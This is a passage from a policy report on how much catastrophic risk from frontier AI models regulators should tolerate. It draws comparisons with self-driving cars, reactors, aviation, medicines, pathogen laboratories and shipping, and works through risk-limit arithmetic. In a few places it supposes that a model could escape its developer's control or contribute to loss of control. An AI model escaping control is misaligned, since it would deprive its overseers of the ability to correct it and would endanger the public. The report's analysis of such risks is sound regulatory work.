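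Judging each release by its marginal risk can also leave no company responsible for the total increase in risk. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, either of which would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Once one company has released its model, the other adds almost no risk by releasing its own. If each expects the other to go first, both can truthfully say that their own decision makes little difference, even though the risk rises a hundredfold.

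This has affected at least one company's policy. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm, to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase, and that it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions would slow the upward drift, but they wouldn't stop it if many companies each made a change that seemed too small to matter.

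Marginal risk may still be the right measure for a single company deciding whether to release a model, since withholding it does little good when an equally dangerous one is freely available. But a regulator can restrict both models. It could measure risk against a world without frontier AI, or limit the total risk from the whole industry. Stavins recommends something similar for power plants: a cap on total pollution, with permits that owners can trade, so that any increase at one plant requires a reduction at another. The United States has used such a system for sulphur dioxide from both old and new plants since 1995. Dividing an overall limit among AI developers would be much harder, because regulators can measure sulphur dioxide at a chimney but have no comparable instrument for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

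### Early control and irreversible harm

There are good reasons to regulate some new technologies more strictly than equally dangerous old ones. For example, it is usually cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one. Hsu (2006) lists this among Congress's reasons for exempting existing plants in 1977. Stavins accepts this reason but warns that it takes a short-term view, because exempting old plants encourages owners to keep them running.

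Early control may be even more valuable for AI. A company can test a model and change its training before millions of people depend on it. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. The case for acting early is weaker if regulators don't yet know which safeguards work, since they may force developers to spend money on the wrong ones.

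*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) points out that when regulators first become aware of a technology, they lack information that may be decisive for how to regulate it. Huber doubted that missing information explained the stricter treatment of new hazards, because people still knew too little about hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. He may have been right about Congress's motives, but the lack of information can still justify screening. AI developers know more about their models than anyone else, and a licensing system gives them a reason to find out more and show it to the regulator.

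Huber preferred to wait for evidence of harm where possible. He had some sympathy for the older system in which courts regulated risk by awarding compensation after an accident. It was slow and erratic, but nobody paid for a risk until it had proved real, and by then the benefits of the activity were known too. Waiting for evidence works for sweeteners and bottles because a country that makes a mistake can count the injuries and change the law. It would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue or to learn from the mistake.

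Huber had heard a version of this objection from critics, who told him that rare catastrophes differ from common hazards and need separate rules. He replied that dividing risks into special categories would paralyse regulators, and that paralysis always favours the old risk over the new one. He wanted agencies to look only at aggregate risk. But aggregate risk is where an AI catastrophe counts most. Even a very small yearly chance of extinction adds thousands of expected deaths, so a regulator who followed Huber's advice to the letter would still need to know what deadlier risk AI was replacing.

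## Self-driving cars and frontier models compared

A self-driving car replaces a human driver, so the risk to compare it with is easy to identify. Regulators can require the car to be at least as safe as a person doing the same job, without deciding how many road deaths are tolerable in absolute terms. Under this standard, the more safely people drive, the less risk the car is allowed to pose.

### Which human driver?

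Railway engineers used relative tolerances before car regulators did. Under the GAMAB principle, from the French for "globally at least as good", a new system must carry no more risk overall than the equivalent system already in use. It is one of three principles in the European railway standard EN 50126, along with ALARP and a limit based on children's death rates. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applies all three to cars. For a car that drives itself only on motorways, the paper uses human driving on German motorways as the reference system.

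The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) reached a similar rule. It held that licensing automated cars is unjustifiable unless they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, "in other words a positive balance of risks". If they are, accidents that remain technically unavoidable are no reason to keep them off the road. The commission gave no number, but according to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), engineers usually take the rule to mean a lower death rate than comparable human-driven cars. A national average is a poor benchmark, because a car that stays on motorways would look safe just by avoiding more dangerous roads. Total deaths can also fall while risk shifts from passengers to pedestrians.

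Britain chose a better-than-average human driver as its benchmark for self-driving cars. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires the government to write principles for judging whether a car can drive itself safely. Under section 2, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), these must aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make the roads safer overall. The government published draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), and required only that the cars be as safe as those drivers. The government argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that a stricter one would delay the benefits and go beyond a draft United Nations regulation with almost the same wording.

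A careful driver can be a much stricter benchmark than an average one. Suppose drunk, tired and distracted drivers cover 10% of all miles and cause 40% of deaths. The remaining drivers cover 90% of the miles and cause 60% of deaths, so their death rate per mile is two-thirds of the average. A self-driving car that is 10% safer than average would still be 35% more dangerous than these remaining drivers.

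Most of the ten principles in the British draft describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The government rejected a numerical target because trials in Britain are too small to produce statistically significant results, accident rates vary between types of road, and crash records become available only after a car is in use. It will instead review the whole fleet's performance every year. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the principles are not yet final. In its 2025 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the government planned to have the detailed regulations ready by the second half of 2027.

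### A limit with no human driver in it

The remaining railway principle, minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), sets an absolute limit. Death rates are lowest at about the age of ten. MEM requires that no single technical system add more than a twentieth of that lowest rate to anyone's yearly risk of death:

R ≤ R_min / 20

Here R is the yearly risk from the system and R_min is the lowest death rate at any age. Dividing by 20 allows for the fact that people are exposed to several technical systems at once. Junietz and colleagues calculate a limit of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ from recent death rates, which implies an R_min of about 5 × 10⁻⁵:

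5 × 10⁻⁵ / 20 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 400,000 a year

The Dutch government reasoned in almost the same way about chemical plants, but allowed them only 1% of the lowest death rate instead of 5%.

Ordinary traffic far exceeds the MEM limit. In South Korea, about 8.5 people in 100,000 died on the roads each year in the mid-2010s, 34 times the limit. If self-driving cars replaced all that traffic and were five times as safe, the risk would still be about seven times the limit, but the cars would easily meet the GAMAB standard.

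Engineers who compare self-driving cars with aircraft also get a much stricter standard. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) puts American road deaths at 1.18 per 100 million miles and commercial aviation deaths at 0.025, and proposes the aviation rate as the target for self-driving cars. That target is 47 times stricter than matching the average driver. The tolerance for a self-driving car therefore depends heavily on which precedent the regulator picks, even though there is an obvious predecessor to compare it with.

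### What the public demands

Surveys suggest that most people would not be satisfied with self-driving cars that were only as safe as human drivers. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, surveyed another 549 in South Korea. Interviewers recruited participants in places such as parks and shopping malls and randomly assigned each to judge either human-driven or self-driving traffic. Participants saw a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how easily they could accept each.

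The researchers then compared the two groups. Half of the South Korean participants accepted a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from human drivers, but only about 1 in 450,000 from self-driving cars. Averaged over several levels of acceptance, South Korean participants wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers and Chinese participants wanted them to be 4.7 times as safe, which the researchers summarise as four to five times. For injuries, the figures were lower, at 4.0 times in South Korea and 2.4 in China.

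In a later experiment, 120 young Koreans considered a self-driving taxi described as five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk as acceptable as another group found the risk of an ordinary taxi, but they were still more frightened than that group.

These answers are a doubtful basis for a legal limit. The actual Korean death rate is more than eight times what half the participants would accept from human drivers, so existing traffic would also be unacceptable by their standard. The samples weren't representative, few people have a good sense of very small probabilities, and none of the participants had ridden in a self-driving car. Liu and colleagues advise against turning their figures directly into regulation.

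People's reasons for demanding more safety from self-driving cars matter as much as how much more they demand. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 292 Chinese students to imagine riding either with a taxi driver or in a self-driving car, each described as exactly as safe as the average driver. On a ten-point scale, trust averaged 6.4 for the taxi driver and 5.4 for the self-driving car. A study of 273 Korean students gave similar results. In both countries, lower trust explained why students found the self-driving car's risk less acceptable, but greater fear did not. Fear did make the Korean students less willing to ride.

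Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, ran three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants and identified two biases. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. The other is that most people think they drive better than average, and those who rate their own driving highest demand the most safety from a self-driving car. A driver who believes she crashes half as often as average would regard a car 10% safer than average as 80% more dangerous than herself. Some drivers who believe this are right, but not all drivers can crash less often than average.

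A regulator has little reason to base a law on drivers' overconfidence. Distrust is harder to dismiss, because passengers can't check a company's safety claims, and the students may have doubted what the researchers told them. If so, independent testing would be a better remedy than a fivefold margin.

### Lives saved by early deployment

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, modelled the effects of allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, allowing them earlier could save up to hundreds of thousands more lives over 15 years, and in some scenarios more than half a million over 30 years.

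A simplified version of the argument shows how these lives would be saved. Suppose 37,000 people die on a country's roads each year, and self-driving cars take over half of all driving as soon as they are allowed. If they are 10% safer than human drivers, they save 1,850 lives a year. If five years on public roads make them 90% safer, they then save 16,650 a year, for a total of about 176,000 over 15 years. If a regulator instead requires them to be 90% safer before allowing them, and developers need 15 years to reach that by testing alone, they save no lives in that time. Only about 9,000 of the 176,000 lives are saved in the first five years. The rest depend on the assumption that cars improve much faster in use than in testing.

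Aviation offers some support for that assumption. Junietz and colleagues report that each new generation of airliners began with a higher rate of fatal accidents than its predecessors, but had the lowest rate within five to ten years. Airlines bought few of the new aircraft at first, so the overall accident rate did not rise. A policy of deploying self-driving cars early could still fail if early crashes turned the public against them. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that people don't judge such risks simply by counting lives.

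The best-known record of self-driving cars in use comes from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. In a peer-reviewed study, Waymo's researchers compared human drivers with the company's cars, which had driven 56.7 million miles with no one behind the wheel by January 2025. According to the summary in *Automated vehicles*, the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, also using Waymo data, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury.

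An 85% reduction means the cars were almost seven times as safe, more than the Korean and Chinese participants asked for. However, the company that sells the rides produced the main study, and the British government quotes the results without confidence intervals. The intervals matter because serious crashes are rare and deaths are rarer. At the American average, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet as safe as human drivers would have an even chance of causing no deaths over that distance. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human average, and 1.3 billion to show that it was a fifth of that average.

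### What frontier models lack

A large fleet can drive a billion miles in a few years, but nobody can collect comparable evidence about AI catastrophes. To show with the same confidence that a model's yearly chance of causing one is below 1 in 10,000, its developer would need about 30,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, or 1,000 years with thirty models running side by side.

Frontier models also have no obvious human baseline. People do cause catastrophes, but no one doing the same job as a frontier model has a known rate of causing accidents that kill a million people. GAMAB requires an equivalent system for comparison, and the closest one is usually the previous model. Requiring each model to be at least as safe as the last would stop the risk per model from rising, but it would also accept whatever risk the first model carried. MEM would avoid this problem because it doesn't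 require a predecessor. But MEM limits the risk to each individual, so it treats a million separate deaths the same as a million deaths in one catastrophe.

Frontier models also lack a natural unit of exposure. A death rate per mile is useful for cars because twice as many miles in the same conditions should produce about twice as many crashes. The risk from a frontier model may hardly depend on how much people use it. A single user could do most of the damage with a few hours of the model's help, and a model could escape its developer's control before it had any customers. A limit on the risk per conversation would also permit more total risk every year as use grew, even if the danger came from something other than use.

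The people at risk are different too. A robotaxi endangers passengers who chose to ride in it and bystanders on nearby streets. A large enough AI catastrophe would kill people who had never used a model and lived far from anyone who had. Junietz and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people accept a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100,000 at work, 1 in 1 million from involuntary risks such as a plane crash, and 1 in 10 million from major technologies such as nuclear power. The last figure would be the tolerance for bystanders.

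The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand, when nobody knows who they will be. Frontier models might meet the same condition if, for instance, they cured diseases that threaten everyone. But their developers would have to show that each person's risk falls. Fewer total deaths would not be enough if healthy young people faced a new danger so that older patients could live longer.

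### A hundred expected deaths a year

Suppose that a frontier model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis that each drive 50,000 miles a year would cover 500 million miles annually. Average American drivers would kill about six people over that distance, so a fleet that killed more would fail a test of equal safety. If regulators adopted the public's demand and required the fleet to be five times as safe, the limit would be slightly more than one death a year. The model is 17 times too dangerous by the first standard and 85 times too dangerous by the second.

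These multiples depend on the size of the fleet:

| Traffic | Miles per year | Deaths per year if as safe as average drivers | Deaths per year if five times as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 robotaxis | 500 million | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| 170,000 robotaxis | 8.5 billion | 100 | 20 |
| All American traffic in 2016 | 3.2 trillion | 37,461 | 7,500 |

A standard that required robotaxis to be only as safe as human drivers would allow 170,000 of them to cause 100 deaths a year, as many as the model is expected to cause. If self-driving cars replaced all American traffic, even a standard five times as strict would allow 75 times as many deaths. A per-mile limit lets total deaths grow with the amount of driving, on the assumption that the benefits grow too. The model's expected deaths aren't tied to any mileage, so a writer can make them look intolerable or trivial by comparing them with a small fleet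 or a large one.

### Are models regulated too laxly?

The small fleet is a vivid example suggesting that they are, but the death counts for the robotaxis and the model measure different things. Six deaths caused by robotaxis replace six that human drivers would have caused, so the net change is zero. The model's 100 expected deaths are a gross figure. If it also prevented 150 deaths a year through better medicine, it would have a positive balance of risks on a simple count. The calculation also treats a million deaths at once as no worse than a million scattered over 10,000 years, which is inconsistent with the Dutch and Swiss limits on large accidents.

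The probability matters much more than either of these points, and 1 in 10,000 was only an assumption. Hubinger's estimate implies a yearly extinction risk of about 1%, or 80 million expected deaths a year. Even if he overstated the risk by a factor of 2,000, expected deaths would exceed annual deaths on American roads. Anyone who gives his estimate much weight can conclude that regulation is too lax without choosing a fleet, but someone who thinks the risk is 1 in a billion can't draw that conclusion from the comparison with cars.

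The British government declined to set a numerical safety limit for self-driving cars, so the absence of one for AI catastrophe is weaker evidence of lax regulation than it seems. The two differ more in procedure. In Britain, a self-driving car will need approval before it carries passengers without a driver, and regulators will then monitor it and can impose penalties. Britain requires no comparable approval before a frontier model is released.

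Monitoring works well for cars because their failures are frequent enough to notice. A fleet that causes six deaths a year has less than a 1% chance of going a year without one. The model in the example has a 99.9% chance of going a decade without a catastrophe, and its record would look perfect until it failed. AI regulators who copied the British system would therefore learn very little from an annual review, and they would have to rely much more on tests before release.

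### Are cars regulated too strictly?

The opposite inference is that if society tolerates 100 expected deaths from a frontier model, it should stop obstructing cars that save lives. If Waymo's 85% reduction also held for deaths, about ten more people would die for every billion miles that people drove instead of its cars. But an official standard that required cars to match a careful driver would probably not exclude a car that good. It might exclude one that is only 10% safer than average, which Kalra and Groves would allow. Whether excluding that car is a mistake depends on how much developers can learn from small fleets. Waymo reached its reported results with limited services in a few cities, which suggests that regulators can allow enough driving for the cars to improve without opening every road to them.

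The official standards for cars are loose compared with other precedents. Traffic as safe as today's would exceed the MEM limit many times over, and airline passengers are far safer per mile. Survey participants asked for the fivefold margin, but neither Britain nor the German commission adopted it. Lax treatment of AI wouldn't show that any of these standards is too strict, since regulators may have neglected the larger risk.

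The argument for learning on the road also depends on mistakes being small. A crash kills a few people, investigators find the cause, and the company corrects every car in the fleet. That justifies tolerating some early deaths from cars, but not an early catastrophe from a frontier model.

Many self-driving cars could also fail at once, because a fleet shares its software. The Ethics Commission accepted automated driving only if conceivable attacks on its computer systems would not do enough harm to permanently shatter public confidence in road transport. If hackers sent a malicious update to a million cars and 1 in 1,000 crashed fatally, at least 1,000 people could die in a day, even if the fleet had been safer per mile than human drivers for years. A regulator who worries about this needs a limit on societal risk for cars too, and can't derive it from a comparison with human drivers.

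## How to choose which hazard AI should be compared with

A fleet of self-driving cars belongs to two groups of hazards. Each car does the job of a human driver, but the shared software makes the fleet resemble a large chemical plant, where one fault can kill many people. A frontier model belongs to many more groups, since it is a commercial product, a piece of software, a tool that criminals can misuse and possibly a threat to everyone alive. Each of these groups, or reference classes, has its own risk tolerance or none. This is the reference-class problem, and anyone who makes a consistency argument needs a reason for choosing one class other than preferring its risk tolerance.

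A similarity between AI and another hazard supports applying that hazard's limit to AI only if regulators would have set a different limit had the hazard lacked the shared feature. For example, data centres and reactors both need a lot of cooling water, but no regulator chose a nuclear limit for that reason, so the similarity doesn't support applying nuclear limits to AI.

### Tolerances and forecasts

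Forecasters also have a reference-class problem, which is easy to confuse with this one. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses reference classes to estimate how likely superhuman AI is to cause extinction. The classes include species that met a more intelligent newcomer, inventions that once seemed threatening, products with serious defects, and known extinction threats such as asteroids. Depending on how he combines them, his estimate of the probability of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

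A forecaster looks for hazards that go wrong for similar reasons, while a regulator looks for hazards that society has similar reasons to accept or refuse. The extinction of many large animals after humans arrived may be evidence of what a more capable species does to others, but it isn't a precedent for how much risk to tolerate, because no regulator decided to allow it. Consent is relevant to the regulator because it may affect how much risk is tolerable, but it doesn't change the probability of an accident.

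The two uses can get mixed up. Freitas-Groff's class of product defects includes the American standard for acceptable cancer risk, alongside the share of cars that manufacturers recall. That standard is a level of risk regulators chose to accept, so it is poor evidence of how often products kill.

Critics of such forecasts complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the classes that suit it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others and that the spread of results is still informative. That is a fair defence of a forecast, but a weaker defence of a risk tolerance. Nobody has argued for the average of a reactor's risk limit and the risk of driving, and no later event could show that this average was the right tolerance.

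### Which resemblances matter

Consent is the best-known reason for treating equal risks unequally. In 1969, the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that people accept voluntary risks a thousand times greater than involuntary ones. He compared American accident records with estimates of what each activity was worth to the people involved, and also concluded that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit.

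In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with about the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Lines with such different slopes cross, so no single ratio describes the gap between them. Starr's involuntary line also had only four points: motor vehicles, airlines, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so the position of that point was arbitrary.

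Starr's other data points were also unreliable. Starr estimated that electricity was worth about $1,000 a year to each American, based on how much of the national income depended on it. Otway and Cohen showed that the industry's own output gave a value of only about $100. Because acceptable risk on Starr's curve rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

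Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control affects what people accept, so the direction of Starr's finding is more reliable than its size. That direction favours comparing AI with the limits that protect people who live near reactors and chemical plants, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have agreed to the risk. *Risk within Reason* gives a reason for caution even about the direction, arguing that society does too little about voluntary risks such as driving and diet, and often overreacts to risks from frontier technologies whose size is hard to estimate. If so, part of the gap between how society treats the two kinds of risk is a mistake that AI regulators shouldn't copy.

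The size of the worst possible accident suggests comparing AI with laboratory research on viruses rather than with aircraft or drugs. A plane crash kills the people on board and perhaps some on the ground, and an unsafe drug harms the people who take it. A virus that escapes from a laboratory can keep spreading, which makes it a much closer match for the AI catastrophes that people fear most. It is also a closer match because it is hard to reverse. Regulators can ground an aircraft or withdraw a drug, but nobody can recall an escaped virus or a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers.

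Reactors, pathogens and AI can all cause harm across borders, but this does little to determine how much risk to tolerate. The American and British nuclear limits don't depend on how close a plant is to a border. Foreigners do have a special complaint, since they bear the risk without a vote on how much is tolerated. But that is an objection to imposed risk, so a writer who counts cross-border harm and imposed risk as separate reasons for strictness may be counting one reason twice.

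Most of the numerical precedents apply less well to deliberate misuse. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals, and aviation's one-in-a-billion figure covers equipment failures but not hijackings. Unlike failing equipment, an attacker who meets a stronger safeguard looks for a weaker one. The closest precedents for misuse are the security rules for dangerous pathogens, explosives and nuclear material, which mostly control who has access rather than setting a tolerable probability of mass murder.

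If AI's benefits are as large and widespread as its developers hope, electricity is the natural comparison. But nobody knows how much extra risk a larger benefit justifies. If AI's benefits were ten times those of electricity, Starr's cubic rule would permit 1,000 times the risk, and Otway and Cohen's curve for involuntary risks would permit a million times. The distribution of benefits also matters, because an AI catastrophe could kill people who had gained almost nothing from AI, whereas a patient who takes a dangerous drug is the person it may cure.

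Aviation's good failure data is a reason to choose it as the comparison. Records don't make deaths more acceptable, but they let a regulator check whether a company has met its limit. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, quote an expert panel that likened present knowledge of AI models to knowledge of growing brains or cells, rather than of aeroplanes or power plants. Touzet and colleagues also studied the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine sectors, and found that each combines estimates of probability with firm guarantees against certain events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees, because they train their models instead of designing each part. Applying aviation's figure to AI therefore sets a demanding limit without the evidence that engineers use to meet it.

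### Do food and medicines belong in the comparison?

In a comparison published by the International Center for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan chose nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines based on two features of advanced AI. Such AI could cause large-scale harm to the public that is hard to predict and impossible to reverse, and the harm could cross national borders. They acknowledged that no industry resembles AI in every important way.

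Nuclear power has both features. Aviation is international, but even a very bad crash kills hundreds of people, not millions. Medicines come closer to having both because of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries gave to pregnant women around 1960. It caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, which its makers had not foreseen. That harm was large, irreversible and international. However, the drug crossed borders because companies sold it abroad, and a country could refuse it, as the United States did. A radioactive cloud or a computer virus can enter a country without its permission.

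Food is a worse match for AI. It also crosses borders mainly through trade, and most of its dangers, such as bacteria and pesticide residues, are familiar. Inspectors can usually trace a bad batch and recall it before it harms more than a small part of the population.

Behrens and Özcan partly concede the point about borders, saying it applies "especially" to nuclear power and aviation. They also chose the four industries because all have well-developed systems for assessing risk. This is a sensible reason to study how those industries license and inspect companies, but not to apply their numbers to AI. Medicines have no general number that could be applied, and Behrens and Özcan note that Danish regulators can change their judgement of a drug as patients report side effects.

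### Reactor, aircraft, drug, laboratory or electricity?

Some people who care little about extinction also favor comparing AI with nuclear reactors. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to weak safety standards for AI in weapons and critical infrastructure. They argue that the risk limits devised for nuclear systems during the Cold War became the precedent for other safety-critical systems, and that AI should not be exempt. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. Their argument is strongest when a model becomes part of a system that already has a risk limit, such as a reactor's controls, and weaker for a general-purpose model that isn't part of such a system.

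Anyone who borrows a figure from Khlaaf and Myers West should check it first. They quote Starr's proposal for nuclear power, which combined an upper limit of 1 death per 10,000 people per year with a much lower design target. The quotation gives the target as both 10⁻⁸ and 0.1 deaths per million people, but 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷.

Campos and colleagues use aircraft as a precedent. A single design flaw can endanger thousands of planes, and a flaw in an AI model is likewise shared by all its copies. The comparison is weaker in that aircraft makers test known parts for known functions. Russell's comparison with medicines has a related weakness. A drug company can give a new drug to a few thousand volunteers and count the side effects, but no trial can measure how often an AI system would cause extinction. The company also tests its drug for particular diseases, while a frontier model has no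 complete list of uses.

In 2023 Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels used in American laboratories, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. This analogy suits a developer that can't estimate the probability that a model will escape but can tell roughly how dangerous the model is.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng prefers to compare AI to electricity. When he opposed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, he argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful applications rather than the general-purpose technology, because the maker of an electric motor can't foresee whether someone will put it in a blender or a bomb. Koessler and colleagues think the objection is valid but not decisive. Courts already decide which consequences of an action a person should answer for, and a regulator could likewise specify which harms count towards a developer's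 limit. The case for limiting the developer is strongest where a single event could do enormous damage and no other company stands between the model and the harm.

The table compares the five analogies. Frontier AI could have every feature listed except good failure records and a numerical tolerance.

| Feature | Reactor | Airliner | Drug | Pathogen laboratory | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
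| Most victims did not choose the risk | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| One accident could kill millions | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harm can keep spreading after the source is shut down | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Harm crosses borders without trade | Yes | Rarely | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Someone could use it to kill many people | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Benefits reach most of society | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
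| Good records of failure | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| General numerical tolerance | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Biological laboratories are the hazard most like AI, but biosafety levels don't set a numerical limit on risk. They prescribe equipment and procedures for each type of organism, so their closest equivalent in AI is a capability threshold. A writer who wants a numerical limit has to take it from a hazard that resembles AI less and adjust it for the differences.

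### How shipping regulators borrowed from aviation

Maritime regulators explicitly adjusted for economic benefit when they based shipping's risk limits on aviation. They kept the ratio of deaths to economic benefit constant and let the limit itself vary. According to Koessler and colleagues, they chose aviation because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. *Societal risk and societal benefits* (Skjong and Eknes, 2002) outlined a way of setting limits for ships when the International Maritime Organization had only begun to debate what risk it should accept. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015) later compared shipping's criteria with those of other industries for the European Maritime Safety Agency.

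With invented figures, the transfer works like this:

1. Suppose airlines earn $800 billion a year and 400 people die in crashes. That is one death for every $2 billion of revenue.
2. A ferry earns $40 million a year. At the same ratio, it may cause 0.02 expected deaths a year.
3. The regulator spreads these deaths over accidents of different sizes with an F-N line, here F(N) = C / N. If the ferry carries at most 1,000 people, the expected deaths are C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1000), or about 7.5C.
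4. C is therefore 0.02 / 7.5, or about 0.0027. The ferry may have a fatal accident about once in 375 years, and may lose all 1,000 people about once in 375,000 years.

This approach is more careful than copying an aviation limit, because it allows a ferry and an oil tanker to have different limits for a stated reason. But it assumes that the death rate airlines have achieved is also the right one to tolerate, which an excellent safety record alone can't establish.

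At the same ratio, an AI developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would be allowed 25 expected deaths a year. But a measure based on revenue misses the value of scientific advances. It would also give no allowance to a free model, however useful, and would give a company a larger allowance if it raised its prices without losing customers. A model that a company uses only for its own research could escape even if it earns nothing directly.

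The F-N line is harder to apply to AI. A ferry's line can end at its maximum number of passengers, but AI's has to extend to 8 billion deaths. Aviation's ratio also doesn't determine the line's slope. With a slope of −1, the 25 deaths would allow a yearly extinction probability of about 1 in 7.5 billion. With a slope of −2, the allowed probability would be more than 500 million times lower.

The people at risk differ too. Most victims of air crashes and ferry accidents bought tickets, so a ratio taken from airlines reflects a bargain between companies and customers, but bystanders who could die in an AI catastrophe have agreed to no such bargain. A shipping regulator can also check the limit against records of past accidents, but when expected deaths come from rare catastrophes, an AI regulator couldn't tell whether a developer causes 25 a year or 25,000. The method might still work for routine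 harms, such as fatal mistakes in medical advice, where investigators can count the deaths and estimate the service's benefits.

### Per model, per company or per year?

Even the right precedent gives the wrong answer if the limit applies to the wrong unit. For example, the FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced three launch limits on expected public casualties, each 30 in a million, with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for debris, toxic release and blast combined. Under the old limits, a rocket with 29 in a million from each hazard passed, although its total was 87 in a million, while a rocket with 40 in a million from debris alone failed. Both would pass under the combined limit.

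The limit counts expected casualties per launch. It is neither a probability of death nor a yearly figure, so a company that launches 50 times a year can use the full limit each time. The rule also loosened the combined limit by more than it appears to. The FAA rounded estimates to one significant figure, so 149 in a million counted as 100 in a million (1 in 10,000) and passed, though it was about two-thirds higher than the old combined limit of 90. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, called the difference between 100 and 149 "real and significant". The FAA replied that nobody could estimate the risk precisely enough to tell them apart. For a new rocket with two successful flights, one approved formula puts the chance of failure at 28%, and there is about a 20% chance that the true figure is at least twice that. Estimates of AI risk differ by much more, so even one significant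 figure would be too precise for an AI limit.

The rule also set separate limits for launch and reentry, each of 1 in 10,000. The risk from a spacecraft that breaks down in orbit and later falls to Earth counts towards neither, because the law lets the FAA license only deliberate reentries. AI rules could leave a similar gap. If one limit covered accidents during training and another covered harm from released models, harm from a model stolen before release might fall under neither.

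Separate limits also add up. Suppose a regulator thinks a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is tolerable, and applies that figure separately to biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control. If ten developers each run five models, and every model just meets all three limits, the total is:

10 × 5 × 3 × 1 in a million = 150 in a million, or about 1 in 6,700 a year

A limit per model would reward a company for splitting one product into several, and regulators would have to decide whether each update counts as a new model. A limit per developer makes it clearer who is responsible, but two companies that merged would lose half their combined allowance. A limit per query suits only harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice.

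The time limit also needs to be chosen carefully. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business cycle, but point out that a terrorist group might need several years to develop a biological weapon. If only deaths within the year counted, an AI developer could ignore that risk. A regulator could instead limit the risk created by each year's decisions, whenever the deaths occur. Because companies offer their models worldwide, the deaths would have to count wherever they happen.

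People who might die in an AI catastrophe face the combined risk from every developer and every scenario. The tolerance should therefore cover that total, and any limit for a model or a company should be a share of it, just as aviation regulators divided their limit for the whole aircraft among 100 possible failures. Those regulators controlled the whole aircraft, but no regulator controls every AI developer in the world, so a national regulator would have to estimate how much of the tolerated risk foreign companies already account for.

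## The tolerable probability of extinction under each precedent

Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have never set a tolerable probability of human extinction. Their existing limits can be extended to an event that kills all 8 billion people alive, but the result depends heavily on the method. The figures below are this report's own calculations, and they range from 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 64 sextillion (6.4 × 10²²) a year.

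### From one death to 8 billion

The simplest method is to apply existing limits on individual risk to extinction unchanged. HSE's upper limit for the public would then allow a 10⁻⁴ probability of extinction per year, and its boundary for broadly acceptable risk would allow 10⁻⁶. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths near a reactor would allow 5 × 10⁻⁷.

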